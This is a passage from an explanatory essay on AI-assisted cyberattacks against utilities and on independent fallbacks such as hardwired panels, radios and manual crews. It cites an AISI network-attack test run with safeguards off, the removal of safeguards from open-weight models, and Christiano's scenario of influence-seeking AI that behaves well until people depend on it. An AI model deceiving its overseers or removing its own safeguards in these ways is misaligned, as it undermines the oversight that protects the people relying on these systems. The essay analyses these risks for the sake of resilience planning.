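The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which are on in the public versions, were off. But anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that open-weight models were closer to the best models than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the latest jumps in ability.

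For backups, the low cost matters most. At $168 a time, one attempt on each of 300 similar networks would cost about $50,000 in computing. A real attacker would also have to gain a foothold in each network and avoid its defenders, which would raise the full cost. But skilled human labour used to limit how many networks one group could attack at once, and AI makes that limit much looser.

If a hardwired panel lets a utility recover from a cyberattack in six hours instead of three days, it saves 66 hours of blackout per attack. That averages 1.3 hours a year if the utility expects one successful attack in 50 years, and 13 hours a year if it expects one in five. The real increase in the panel's value could be larger, because twenty utilities attacked in the same week would compete for the specialists and spare controllers that a utility attacked alone could borrow from its neighbours. Crews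 could still work breakers by hand at all twenty if each company had kept its own crews and controls.

So far this is mostly a forecast. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in November 2026 of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. AI was helping to uncover more weaknesses, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. AI also helps defenders find and fix those weaknesses, and a utility that repairs its systems quickly may gain more from doing so than from keeping a local control panel.

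### Old digital equipment is a target

A crank on a breaker or a lamp wired directly to a contact contains no program to attack, but some old equipment does. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in legacy technology across critical national infrastructure, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the security think tank RUSI's report of a speech by the NCSC's chief executive. A twenty-year-old programmable controller that no longer gets security updates is an easy target for such attacks. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience, which should mean replacing a lot of old equipment.

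Copper phone lines depend partly on software, because the exchange that connects the call uses it even though the wire does not. Analogue radio can work without any software, but it remains vulnerable to false signals like those on Poland's railways.

### Could an AI failure become irreversible?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that society could come to rely so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. He called this a "correlated automation failure" and thought it would most likely happen during another shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. His main concern was AI systems that seek influence and behave well until people can no longer do without them.

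Christiano's argument extends fairly naturally to phone lines and control panels, though he did not discuss them. If many companies use AI from a few suppliers, one bad update or shared flaw could affect them all, which would be a common-cause failure. Engineers would then need to talk to each other, reach the equipment and run it while they repaired the software. If their phones, maps and controls all depended on the failed systems, each repair would have to wait for another. A few phones, radios and panels outside those systems would let them begin repairs.

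People are part of the fallback too. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who takes over only when automation fails gets little practice and then has to deal with the hardest situations. The nearest measurements of this with AI come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after Polish doctors began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, the share of examinations without AI in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused part of the fall, and the result may not apply to control rooms.

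In Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial of software that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Losing the software would have made little difference to patients. But these dispatchers had learned to recognise cardiac arrests without it, and people who join a centre that has used AI alerts for years will not have done so.

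### New equipment can be independent too

Christiano's argument doesn't require the fallback to be old. A generator with its own fuel is independent of the grid whether it was built in 1975 or 2025. Modern handheld radios can communicate directly without a network, and a utility can install a new panel with its own wires, as Britain is doing at Hinkley Point C. A satellite phone works without the local exchange and masts. It still needs a charged battery, a clear view of the sky and the satellite operator's software, so it can work during a blackout, but some cyberattacks could disable it.

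For most organisations, buying such equipment is probably better value than maintaining a whole copper network or a national transmitter for rare emergencies. They can choose it for the purpose, test it and put it where they need it. But somebody has to buy it before the failure, and the people who retire the old system often have no duty to do so. Unlike line power, which came with the phone, new equipment also needs a budget, replacement batteries and someone who remembers where it is kept.

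Failures so far give more reason to worry about electricity and ordinary software than about AI. Power cuts knocked out phones after Storm Arwen and during the Iberian blackout, and ordinary telecoms faults reportedly caused the failures at Newark and in Spain's 112 service. That is a reason to fix batteries and shared software first, and batteries and separate radios would also help in an AI failure.

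It is weaker evidence about how dangerous AI will be in future. Much of the AI in grids still only advises people, so it has had few chances to cause an outage directly, and companies that cannot reconstruct what their AI did may miss its role in an outage. The two most important questions here have no public answer: how long a control room could work with its AI switched off, and how much that time shrinks as experienced staff retire. As a simple first test, a utility could switch the AI off for a quiet shift with the usual engineers on duty, then repeat the test with the newest ones.
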